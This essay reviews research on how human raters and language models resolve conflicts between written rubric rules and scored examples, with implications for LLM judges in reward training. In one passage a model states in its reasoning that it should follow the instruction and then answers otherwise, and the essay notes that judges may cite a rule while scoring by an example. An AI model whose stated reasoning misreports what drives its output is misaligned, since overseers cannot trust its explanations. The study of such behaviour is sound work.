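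Jo-Anne LeFevre and Peter Dixon came closer to testing an open contradiction in *Do Written Instructions Need Examples?* (1986). They gave people written instructions for solving reasoning problems and an example that conflicted with those instructions. Over six experiments, most people consistently followed the example and disregarded the instructions. Unlike an example of how to solve a problem, though, a scored answer doesn't show people exactly what to do, because the grader has to work out why it earned its score.

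## What do trained essay raters and data labelers follow in practice?

Essay marking is probably the closest long-established practice to rubric grading. Testing programs give their scorers both written scoring guides and anchor papers. Like labelers, these scorers read real prose rather than look at drawings of animals. They also have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, since a program can dismiss them for scoring badly.

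### How essay scorers learn a rubric

The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests American students in writing, mathematics and other subjects. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs it, gives each scorer a training packet. According to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), the packet includes the question, a scoring guide, anchor papers, practice papers and qualifying papers. The trainer reads aloud the question and then the guide's description of each score level before the scorers go through the anchor papers and practise on new ones.

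For questions with long answers, scorers must also pass a test. Under the rules in NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008), they mark two sets of 10 to 12 papers that already have official scores. On a six-point scale, at least 70% of their scores must match the official ones exactly. Anyone who falls short may get more training, work on probation or leave the team.

This test measures agreement with the people who set the official scores, and they could have departed from the guide. Suppose they made the same mistake as the company in the Everest case and gave a 4 to detailed answers with one false statement. A scorer who enforced the cap would be marked wrong on every such paper, while one who went by resemblance to the anchor papers would be marked right. A rule-following scorer could still pass if there were only one or two of these papers, because the 70% threshold allows a few misses. If there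 were many, the test would favor people who follow the examples.

NCES takes precautions that should make conflicts between a scoring guide and its example papers rare. A committee of educators and subject specialists checks each guide against students' answers from a pilot test and oversees the choice of example papers. Staff pick the training papers from 200 sample answers per question, and the committee uses the same answers to refine the guide. Trainers can still revise the guide or the papers during training, mostly at the pilot stage, and each training paper has a note explaining its score. A company that edits its rules and examples separately has no such process to keep them consistent.

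Even with this training, scorers often disagree. On eight writing questions for eighth-graders in 2007, two scorers gave an essay exactly the same score between 57% and 68% of the time. If a conflict between the rubric's rules and its examples affected only a few essays, it would be hard to notice among so many ordinary disagreements. Higher agreement wouldn't rule out such a conflict, because scorers who all follow the same faulty anchor paper will agree.

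### Should the guide or the anchor papers come first?

Testing programs give scorers different advice on what to follow when a rubric and its examples disagree. *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* (Geisinger, Römhild and Chin, 2012) describes how Florida trained its essay scorers. Fourth-grade scorers received a rubric and 18 anchor papers, with a weak, a middling and a strong paper for each of the six scores. An observer noted that the rubric was ultimately the basis for scoring, but that the training encouraged scorers to compare essays more with the anchor papers than with the rubric. Scorers were also told that an official score would not change "no matter what you say".

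The State of Oregon's *Facilitator's Guide to Leading the Scoring Session* advises raters to compare each paper with the scoring guide and to avoid comparing papers with each other, because very different papers can deserve the same score.

But Oregon doesn't let raters challenge its sample papers either. Facilitators are supposed to explain each official score in the language of the scoring guide, without debating whether the score is valid. If a score contradicted the guide, raters would probably learn a strained reading of the rule, and the score would not change.

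Florida's results suggest that anchor papers can have a large effect. In 2012 the state raised its expectations for supporting detail and correct English, and the committee that chose the anchor papers applied the stricter criteria. Scores fell sharply, and only 27% of fourth-graders reached the old passing score of 4. A passing score of 3, which about 81% reached, came closest to matching the pass rates of earlier years.

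Geisinger and colleagues think scorers probably learned the stricter standard in training and applied it faithfully. They consider it unlikely that students' writing had become so much worse in a year. However, trainers also told scorers about the changes to the written rubric, so the anchor papers weren't the only reason scores fell. The state had also gone from one scorer per essay to two. An essay with a 3 and a 4 now averaged 3.5 and missed the passing score, while a single scorer might have given it a 4.

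### One rubric with two sets of anchor papers

Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2009), in *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, came closer to isolating the effect of the anchor papers. They had raters score the same student writing with the same rubric but two different sets of anchor papers, one from a single grade and the other from three grades. Both the scores and the ranking of the essays differed between the two sets.

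Suppose a rubric requires "well-developed ideas" for a 4. A page with three supporting points may look well developed next to classmates' work, but thin next to a 4-point anchor paper by an older student.

For training AI models, a change in how answers rank matters more than a change in how high they score. If every answer loses a point, a labeler still prefers the same answer in each pair, and GRPO cancels the lost point by subtracting the group's average reward. But a change in ranking reverses some of the preference labels.

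Different groups of raters worked under the two conditions, so the anchor papers may not be the whole explanation. Popp and colleagues analyzed the scores with Rasch models, which can estimate an essay's quality separately from the rater's severity. They presume that the anchor papers caused the difference, rather than one group being more severe overall. A uniformly stricter group would also tend to lower every score without changing the ranking. But if one group cared more about grammar and the other more about ideas, they would have ranked the essays differently even with identical anchor papers. An experiment that randomly assigned many raters to the two sets of anchor papers would make this explanation much less likely.

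The anchor papers also didn't have to contradict the rubric to have this effect, since both sets were supposed to illustrate its score levels. The study is therefore good evidence that examples affect how raters interpret a rule that leaves room for judgment. It doesn't show whether raters would follow an example that broke a clear rule, such as the cap on answers with false statements.

Weaker evidence from Tennessee points in the same direction. Matthews (2000), in *Anchor paper selection procedures and their impact on direct writing assessment*, studied the state's writing test from 1993 to 1998. The anchor papers didn't represent the whole student population, and the regions that supplied more of them had higher average scores. Scorers may have been more lenient with essays that resembled the anchor papers. But anchor papers illustrate low scores as well as high ones, so resemblance wouldn't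 always help a student. The regions that supplied more anchor papers might also have had better writers.

### What raters say while they score

Comparing scores can show that anchor papers matter, but not how a rater reaches a decision. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, asked four raters to think aloud as they each scored 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They gave every text a score from 0 to 5 in each of four categories. All four raters had taught English for at least ten years and had rated this test for at least two.

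The raters mostly seemed to follow the written scale. About 89% of their comments while scoring concerned features that the scale mentions, and correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. Difficulties arose when the scale didn't fit the text.

One task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition. Some candidates instead argued that they deserved to win it. Under the scale, a text that is "entirely inappropriate to given context" gets a 1 for task fulfilment, however clear it is. But the trainers had expected problems with relevance, so they had discussed examples of problematic texts with the raters and encouraged tolerance. According to the raters' notes, a text was acceptable as long as it had something to do with the topic.

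This is close to a conflict between a written rule and the training that comes with it, and each rater handled it differently. On two such texts:

- Rater 1 gave both a 1, quoting the scale, although she thought the score for the second was rather harsh.
- Rater 2 gave the first a 2. For the second, she read the tolerant notes aloud and decided that the text still wasn't relevant enough. She then compared it with the first, which was shorter, and gave it a 3.
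- Rater 3 didn't mention relevance for either text and worried only about whether the meaning was clear.
- Rater 4 had no problem with the relevance of the first text but marked the second one down for it.

Lumley observes that Rater 2 seems to have largely set the training aside when she scored the second text. More generally, Lumley concludes that the training on relevance didn't work as intended, because the raters interpreted it inconsistently. For Rater 1, at least, the wording of the scale seems to have mattered more than the trainers' examples. LeFevre and Dixon found the reverse, that most people followed the example, but the evidence from Lumley comes from one rater and two texts. Rater 1 also had the scale in front of her, while the examples came from an earlier training session.

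Sometimes raters followed neither the written rules nor the examples. Rater 3 struggled with a very short text that seemed to deserve a 4 for task fulfilment. "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four," she said. The scale doesn't mention length, but she felt that a 4 should have more in it. She eventually gave the text the 4 but lowered its presentation score from 4 to 3, citing a couple of spelling errors, which Lumley calls a "feeble pretext".

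According to Lumley, raters form an impression of a text on first reading and then have to reconcile it with the wording of the scale through "a somewhat indeterminate process". They often use the scale more to justify a score than to choose one. As in Allen's work with imaginary animals, people's accounts of their own decisions may be unreliable, so a labeler's written explanation citing a rule is weak evidence that the rule determined the score.

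Lumley chose texts that had already received surprising scores, so these difficulties are probably less common in everyday marking. Lumley also found that training can produce consistent scores, though it doesn't remove the tension between the scale and the rater's impression.

First impressions make it hard to measure how often labelers follow an example. Suppose a labeler gives the long, flawed Everest answer a 4. The worked example might be the reason, or the labeler might like detailed answers and would have given it a 4 anyway. To tell the difference, the company would need similar labelers to score the same answers without the example. The example would account for only the increase in 4s among labelers who saw it.

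### Patterns that labelers copy from examples

Research on data labeling has mostly studied workers who write new items for a dataset instead of grading existing ones. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks for language models, where the instructions for workers typically combined a short task description with several examples. For each benchmark, the paper identified the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the items workers had written. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected items.

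In one set of questions, about how long events last, all three examples contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the test questions that workers wrote. Workers might have used the phrase without any prompting, since it is the obvious way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the instructions included examples and in 38% when they didn't. In the other task, the pattern "what is the name" appeared in 32% of the questions with examples and 8% without.

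Ten students is a very small sample, but both differences are large. The examples seem to have caused much of the repetition, though ordinary English explains some of it.

Simply adding more examples may not help. In five of the 14 benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the instructions, and these benchmarks had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, such as a different random selection for each worker from a growing pool.

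Workers who wrote yet another "how long" question were still following the instructions. The examples narrowed a task that allowed much more variety, much as a skewed selection of examples can narrow a rubric.

Copying an opening phrase is also much easier than copying a standard of judgment. Labelers might still pick up a simple pattern, such as long answers getting high scores, but Parmar and colleagues didn't test this.

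### Models trained on the copied patterns

Parmar and colleagues also measured how the repetition affected models. For seven of the benchmarks, they trained models only on items with the pattern, then tested them on items with and without it. They scored answers by F1, a measure of accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The largest gap was on DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning whose typical question asks how many points, yards or touchdowns there were. The model scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. Parmar and colleagues used two sizes of a language model called T5 for the other six benchmarks, and the table shows averages over those six.

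| Model | Training items | F1 with the pattern | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5 | Only those with the pattern | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| Larger T5 | Only those with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Smaller T5 | All | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| Larger T5 | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The smaller model lost about 16% of its score outside the pattern, and the larger one about 8%. Parmar and colleagues report a loss of 24.5% for smaller models, but that average includes DROP, which has no result for a larger model. They conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to the pattern. The evidence is weaker for BART, another language model they tested, whose smaller version lost 28% and larger version 22%.

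The narrow training data must have caused part of the gap between scores inside and outside the pattern. Items outside the pattern might be harder, which would produce a gap regardless of the instructions, but difficulty alone can't explain how unevenly scores rose after training on all the items. The smaller T5's score rose by 4 points outside the pattern and by less than 1 inside it. On DROP, the score outside the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9.

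These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and they learned to answer questions, not to predict a grader's scores, so the exact losses are a poor guide to what would happen with a reward model. But a reward model trained on data with a narrow pattern can probably also do well on test data with the same pattern and much worse on other data.

### The wording and order of guidelines

Instructions can influence workers even without worked examples. In *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Hansen and Søgaard (2021) studied two collections of conversations in which a person played a digital assistant. In one, the assistants asked users about their movie tastes. More than half of the sentences in the assistants' guidelines contained a form of the word "like". The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of users repeated it in their first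 reply.

Hansen and Søgaard trained a language model, BERT, to recognise statements of preference in these conversations. Its F1 score was 79.1 on the original test data, but 73.8 when they replaced "like" with "am out of this world passionate about". On movie discussions from Reddit, it scored 65.9. Replacing some of the "likes" in the training data with synonyms raised the Reddit score to only 67.5, so overuse of "like" explains only a small part of the drop on Reddit. Most of it probably comes from other differences between Reddit comments and spoken conversations.

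The other collection, Taskmaster-1, allows a cleaner comparison because its creators used two sets of guidelines. For conversations about movie tickets, one set listed the movie first, then the city and the theater, while the other reversed that order. Hansen and Søgaard compared these lists with the order in which about 900 conversations mentioned the three items.

| | Movie listed first | Theater listed first |
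|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the movie before the city | 75% | 57% |
| Conversations with the movie before the theater | 88% | 86% |
| Conversations with the city before the theater | 90% | 92% |

Hansen and Søgaard conclude that the guidelines clearly influenced the conversations. That's true for the movie and the city, but the theater nearly always came last, even when the guidelines put it first. People presumably find it natural to name a city before a theater in it. As with Lumley's raters, the instructions made almost no difference except when people had no strong preference of their own.

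### Is there direct evidence from preference labelers?

In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had 1,013 Americans decide whether sentences about cloning or the minimum wage contained an argument. This task is closer to grading because it involves judging existing text. Each person used one of four guidelines, and each guideline was applied to the same 600 sentences. The amount of disagreement between men and women, and between liberals and conservatives, depended heavily on the guideline. But the guidelines differed in several ways, so the results can't separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of the examples.

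One of the original guidelines seems to contradict its creators' definition of a claim as the assertion that an argument aims to prove, or its conclusion. Under the guideline, labelers should accept a statement if it would sound natural after "because", as a reason for or against a topic. The example topic is a proposal to ban the sale of violent video games to minors. The proposal is the conclusion, and the statement that labelers should accept is only a reason for it.

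Jakobsen and colleagues explain that the creators used a special definition, under which a claim is any general statement that directly supports or contests the topic, so a reason can count as a claim. A reader with only part of the documentation could easily see a contradiction. The case doesn't show what labelers would do about one, because Jakobsen and colleagues changed the wording of the "because" test before their experiment.

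In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reviews research on what influences labelers and warns that guidelines can anchor their judgments. The studies Beck cites on guidelines found that giving labelers guidelines improves their labels and that the wording affects the results. These studies didn't test what labelers do when a rule and an example disagree.

Beck also describes an experiment in which people rated a tweet as less hateful if they had just seen a more hateful one. An excellent worked example might similarly make a merely good answer look worse, in which case it would influence the score without the labeler following it.

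None of these studies gave preference labelers an example that conflicted with a written rule, so we don't know how often they follow the example in such cases. It probably depends partly on how the company checks their work. If the person who chose the flawed Everest example also scored the answers used to test labelers, labelers who want to keep their jobs have a good reason to give the long answer a 4.

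## What do language models do when examples contradict an instruction?

Researchers have often tested how language models handle prompts whose parts conflict. Most of these experiments use simple tasks such as translation or arithmetic, so they can show how the models used as LLM judges handle a contradiction, but not how those models grade.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it. If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, and ends with Egypt, a capable model will continue with Cairo, even though the prompt doesn't mention capitals. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from examples in the prompt, without further training. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" would produce the same answer without the examples. An LLM judge with a full rubric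 gets both instructions and examples.

### Early experiments with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models examples of tasks such as sentiment analysis, usually 16 at a time, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to learn what sort of text and labels to expect. If LLM judges worked the same way, a wrong score on a worked example would hardly affect their grading.

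But random labels don't teach a model any alternative rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested flipped labels instead, marking positive reviews as negative and vice versa. Small models kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, while large ones could follow the flipped version. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipping the labels usually made predictions significantly worse. The company's faulty Everest example is more like a flipped label than a random one, because it suggests a definite rule that plenty of detail makes up for a false statement.

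*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) helps explain the results for small models. Inside three of these models, it measured the influence of twelve examples of words labeled "animal" or "food" and the influence of the labels' ordinary meanings. The two were about equally strong, so they nearly cancelled out when the labels were swapped.

In these experiments, the examples contradicted what a model had learned in training. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested examples that contradicted a written instruction. They gave the model T5 either the right description of a task or the description of a different task, with or without two correct examples. The table shows T5's accuracy on two kinds of task.

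| | Judging whether a question is answerable | Judging whether one text follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Right description, no examples | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Right description, with examples | 63.6% | 46.6% |
| Wrong description, no examples | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Wrong description, with examples | 53.3% | 28.3% |

The examples restored much of the performance, but the wrong description still lowered it. Gu and colleagues conclude that a random instruction with good examples mostly beats a correct instruction alone. However, in the six task categories they scored by exact match, it did better in three and worse in the other three.

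T5 is a very old model. Developers have since put far more effort into training models to follow instructions, so newer models could be more likely to follow the written rule when examples contradict it.

### An instruction against a scripted history

Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this on 13 more recent models in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. In each trial, a user tells the model how to answer every question, for example by always saying "USA". The conversation then continues with between 1 and 50 prewritten answers, attributed to the model, that all do something else, such as saying "EU". Finally, the user asks one more question and the model answers for itself.

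In five conditions, the model had to repeat a fixed word or sentence. In another eight, it had to do a fuller task, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted answers were in French, or writing JavaScript when they were in Python. Camassa and Shiller tried 12 different numbers of scripted turns, with 35 sets of questions for each.

On average, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time with fixed outputs and 43% with fuller tasks. The table also shows when each model switched, meaning the smallest number of scripted turns at which it followed the instruction at most half the time.

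| Model | Followed instruction, fixed outputs | Switched at | Followed instruction, fuller tasks | Switched at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
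| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The percentages depend on how many long conversations Camassa and Shiller chose to include, so the number of turns before a model switched is easier to interpret. With fixed outputs, four models switched after one scripted turn, and the median was two turns. With fuller tasks, the median was six.

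A more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to follow the instruction. Qwen3 235B is much larger than Llama 3.3 70B, yet it followed the fixed-output instructions 1% of the time, while Llama followed them 99% of the time. Camassa and Shiller checked two standard benchmarks, and neither reliably predicted the fixed-output results. They don't know why the Llama models did so well, but suggest that Meta may have emphasized instructions more in training.

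The exact figure for GPT-5.2 is uncertain. Camassa and Shiller's table of all 13 models gives 10% for fixed outputs and a switch after one turn. Their table comparing models with and without reasoning gives 17% and a switch after two turns for what seems to be the same model. Camassa and Shiller don't explain the difference, but both figures are low.

The content of the instruction also mattered. Models followed an instruction to keep saying "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, and one to keep saying "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed fixed-output instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with its training and 6% when they didn't. A judge might therefore keep following a rule against false statements longer than an arbitrary formatting rule. But when models had to express the same two attitudes in full answers, the average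 gap was only 4 points, and Kimi K2 followed the "dislikes being helpful" instruction far more often than the opposite instruction.

### Why scores may be especially vulnerable

Camassa and Shiller considered two possible reasons why models resisted longer in the fuller tasks. The model had to engage with each question, and its answers varied from one turn to the next. They ran further tests on three models to separate the effects of these two factors.

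In one test, the model had to read each question and classify it in one word, as "science" or "humanities", while the scripted answers were all "economics". In the other test, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals while the scripted answers were about geography, or the reverse. The table shows how often models followed the instruction.

| | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
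|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences unrelated to the question | 40–42% | 79–94% | 51–73% |
| Fuller tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Writing varied sentences did far more than engaging with the question to keep Gemma and GPT-5.2 following the instruction. Llama showed the opposite pattern, but it followed the instruction so often in the one-word tests that it had little room to improve. The sentences were also longer than the one-word answers, so length might partly explain the results.

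This is a problem for grading because a judge's output can be as short as "4", even when the judge has to read the answer very closely, so the job looks a lot like one-word classification. A judge that explains its score before giving it would produce more varied text, which might help, but Camassa and Shiller didn't test this.

However, the scripted answers in the classification test were all the same word, while a rubric's examples usually have several different scores, so the judge can't just repeat one. To follow the company's faulty example, it would have to infer the standard that gave a detailed answer a 4 despite a false statement, then apply that standard to a new answer. That is probably harder than copying "economics", so the low instruction-following rates may overstate the risk that a judge will follow faulty examples over the written rules.

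### Reasoning and warnings

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without writing out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning helped both. With fixed outputs, GPT-5.2 went from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 from 2% to 68%. With fuller tasks, GPT-5.2 went from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%. According to the paper's text, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched at 43 turns in the fuller tasks, but in the comparison table it never switches, and 43 is the figure for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The table is probably right, since 43 is also the figure for the version without reasoning in the results for all 13 models.

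A model can notice the conflict and still follow the examples. In one trial, Hermes-4 was instructed to translate into Russian, but the 43 scripted answers were in French. In its written reasoning, it noted the conflict and decided that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, so it answered in French. A judge could likewise take the 4 in the Everest rubric as a sign of what the company really wanted.

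In another trial, Hermes-4 reasoned that every answer from then on should be "USA", but answered "EU". A judge might similarly cite the right rule in its explanation but follow the example in its score. The explanation would then be weak evidence of how it reached the score, as explanations were for Lumley's essay raters.

Camassa and Shiller also tried warning six models that the earlier answers were scripted and reminding them to follow the instruction. Five improved, with Gemma-3 12B gaining the most, from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain of 8 points could easily be due to chance. The closest equivalent in a rubric would be to state that the rules take precedence over the examples. This is easy to add, but a developer should check that it works on the particular model.

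### Quoted examples and newer models

In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, the scripted answers appear as the model's own, so each conversation looks like a record of the model ignoring the instruction, perhaps dozens of times. A rubric's worked examples are usually quoted text with scores that somebody else gave. But a developer could accidentally recreate the experiment by formatting the examples as earlier turns in which the judge gave those scores.

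Quoted examples can also influence a model. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks physics students questions about their ideas. Its prompt included an example about two buses in outer space, meant only to show how to structure a question. The chatbot repeatedly drifted towards deep-space scenarios in unrelated conversations. The developers blame the example and advise auditing examples as carefully as rules. This is an anecdote, but it involves a single quoted example rather than a long scripted history.

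Newer models have replaced many of those that Camassa and Shiller tested. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a later group with 3,500 prompts, each containing a false theory, several quoted examples that follow it, and a question about the real world. In one prompt, a user claims that the average force on an object is its mass times its final speed, divided by the time taken. The user works through three examples and then asks about a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false theory gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. The correct formula uses the change in speed, which gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 newtons.

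Li and colleagues counted how often each model gave the true answer, leaving out replies that matched neither answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at 55%, followed by Kimi K3 at 45%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 14%.

They also removed parts of the prompts and retested a family of smaller Qwen3 models. Removing the examples raised the share of true answers by 30 percentage points on average, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by only 8. The examples apparently misled the models more than the stated theory did. But these were base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions.

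A reasonable objection to this benchmark is that a model that answers 24 to the prompt about force may have understood the physics and assumed that the user wanted an answer within the theory. The user defines an invented quantity as the object's "actual average net force" and then asks for it. The theory and the examples also agree, so the model doesn't have to choose between a written rule and an example. The Everest rubric, by contrast, explicitly states the cap on false statements, which gives a judge a clearer reason to reject the example.

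How a model handles such conflicts depends partly on its training. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts where the examples' rule sometimes applied to the question and sometimes didn't, and its share of true answers rose from 21% to 43%. An older method, which only trains models to learn better from examples, reduced the share to 4%. *Watch and Learn* (2026) found that a model that handles images relied less on the examples when its training prompts stated the rule than when it had to work the rule out from them. A developer who replaces one judge with another could therefore get different scores from the same contradictory rubric.

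### One wrong example among several right ones

Almost all of the examples in these experiments contradicted the instruction, but a real rubric is more likely to contain one bad example among several good ones. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied this situation with four small models in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*.

In one task, Jiao and colleagues had a model work out what an unknown arithmetic symbol means. If the prompt shows that 4 ? 2 = 6 and 3 ? 5 = 8, the symbol must mean addition. They then changed one example to follow a different operation, such as 3 ? 5 = 15. In their other task, models had to learn the meanings of invented words.

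One bad example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. Accuracy fell even with seven correct examples and only one bad one. When the bad example turned a correct arithmetic answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer matched the example's operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B, so the models were often following the example, not just getting confused. The drop in accuracy also depended on the bad example's position in the list.

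The prompt gave the models no written rule. If it had said that the symbol meant addition, they might have ignored the odd example, as a judge might ignore a score that breaks a clear rule. However, every correct arithmetic example was evidence against the bad one. Adding seven correctly scored short answers to the Everest rubric would not help a judge score detailed answers with one false statement, because the faulty example would still be the only one of that kind.

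### Rules and examples inside the model

Jiao and colleagues also looked at how the conflict develops inside the models, which process a prompt through a series of layers. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to detect which arithmetic operations the model's internal activity represented. The classifiers detected both the correct and the wrong operation in the early and middle layers, but the model began to favour an answer only in the late ones.

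Researchers traced part of the problem to particular attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads drew too heavily on certain positions in the list of examples, and others, in later layers, pushed the model towards the wrong operation. Switching off a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether an instruction and a set of examples end up as the same thing inside a model. They used 50 simple tasks, such as matching countries with capitals, and followed these steps:

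- They recorded each head's average output while the model did a task successfully.
- They gave the model an uninformative prompt, inserted one head's recorded output, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.
- They picked the 20 heads that helped most and added up their recorded outputs, then inserted the total into the model to see if it would do the task without being told to.

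The researchers computed one total from examples and another from instructions. Both worked, but they came from mostly different attention heads. The two sets of top 20 heads shared only 7 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Inserting both totals usually worked better than inserting one, although for some models, inserting the same total twice did about as well.

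*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) reports that when models infer a rule from labeled examples, the rule directly influences the answer mainly through the positions of the labels. In a rubric, the labels would be the printed scores.

This suggests that a judge doesn't necessarily combine the rules and examples into a single standard before it scores an answer. The two may affect the score through partly separate routes, a little like the rule and example routes in Brumby and Hahn's model of human categorization. But Davidson and colleagues only used instructions and examples that agreed, so they didn't observe what happens when the two conflict.

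### When an example changes what a rule means

An example can also weaken a rule without openly contradicting it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a model to treat one word as if it were another, using 870 word pairs. For example, a model told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" might have to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (here, "letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

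Next, they put one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", between the instruction and the unfinished sentence. The instruction hadn't forbidden this use of "mouse", but the added sentence undid most of the instruction's effect, and the model went back to favouring "mouse". A sentence that implied the opposite redefinition also reversed the model's preference.

These sentences had almost no effect without an instruction to interfere with. To learn what a worked example does, a developer should therefore test it together with the rules.

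The model might have repeated whichever word it had just read. That would fit both reversals, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in another condition an ordinary sentence made the word it contained less likely. The experiment used only one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and a very strange kind of instruction. Still, rubrics depend on how a judge understands particular words. If an example gives a 4 to an answer with a false statement, a judge might conclude that "false statement" means only serious errors.

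### Does the first or the last line win?

Rubrics usually put the rules before the examples, so order alone could favour one of them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested order effects on 14 open-weight models, collecting almost 1.9 million replies. They gave the models conflicting instructions, such as two different naming styles for the same data.

When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first one only 23% to 63% of the time. These figures leave out replies that followed neither instruction.

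This may help explain why so many models abandoned the instruction in Camassa and Shiller's test, where it came first and the scripted answers followed in separate turns. When a rubric fits in one message, models might favor the rules instead. But a worked example isn't an instruction, so the result may not carry over. A developer could swap the order of the rules and examples and check whether the scores on conflict items change.

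Order mattered much less in *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026), which gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. The models took one side in 45% of their replies and compromised in 30%. They could compromise because a reply can partly favor the buyer, whereas Laddha and colleagues' instructions allowed no middle ground.

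A judge that scores from 1 to 5 can also give a score between those implied by the rules and the example. The rules allow at most a 2 for the long Everest answer and the example implies a 4, so a judge might give it a 3. That breaks the rule without matching the example, and gives the long answer the same score as the short, correct one.

An explicit ranking can help. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by priority, the largest Qwen model followed the ranking 95% of the time with reasoning and 76% without. These figures again exclude replies that followed neither instruction. The results are more encouraging than the mixed results of Camassa and Shiller's warning, perhaps because Laddha and colleagues tested a conflict between two plain instructions rather than between an instruction and a long run of examples.

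Models seldom mention the conflict on their own. When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time, but they stated it openly in only 22% of ordinary replies. Laddha and colleagues tested conflicts between two instructions and found that, among replies that followed one of them, no model flagged or hedged the conflict more than 3% of the time. They note a similar result from ConInstruct, a benchmark of conflicting constraints. A company that wants its judge to report contradictions in a rubric should probably ask about them separately, before the judge starts scoring.

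## What does an LLM judge do with a rubric that contradicts itself?

No one seems to have published an experiment that gives an LLM judge a clear written rule and a scored example that breaks it, then counts which one the judge follows. Some researchers have come close by changing the scores on a judge's examples while keeping every example correct. Others have changed the written rules and left the examples out. These experiments suggest that many judges would score the long Everest answer without mentioning the conflict, but they don't show what the score would be.

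### Correct examples also shift scores

Worked examples usually make a judge more accurate. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark a university programming exam taken by 570 students and compared the results with the average of two human graders. Two worked examples per question cut Qwen3-Coder-30B's average error from 4.50 to 3.34 points out of 35, and Gemini Flash-Lite's from 3.34 to 3.03. On a second exam, marked out of about 65, Qwen's error fell from 11.12 to 5.84. The scores on the examples came from stronger Gemini models, so the weaker models may have improved partly by copying a better marker.

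It also matters who writes the examples. *ResearchRubrics* found that short examples inside the criteria improved agreement with humans by 2 to 3% when judges chose from three grades, and by slightly more with yes-or-no grading. But agreement fell when a language model rewrote the criteria and added its own qualifiers and examples.

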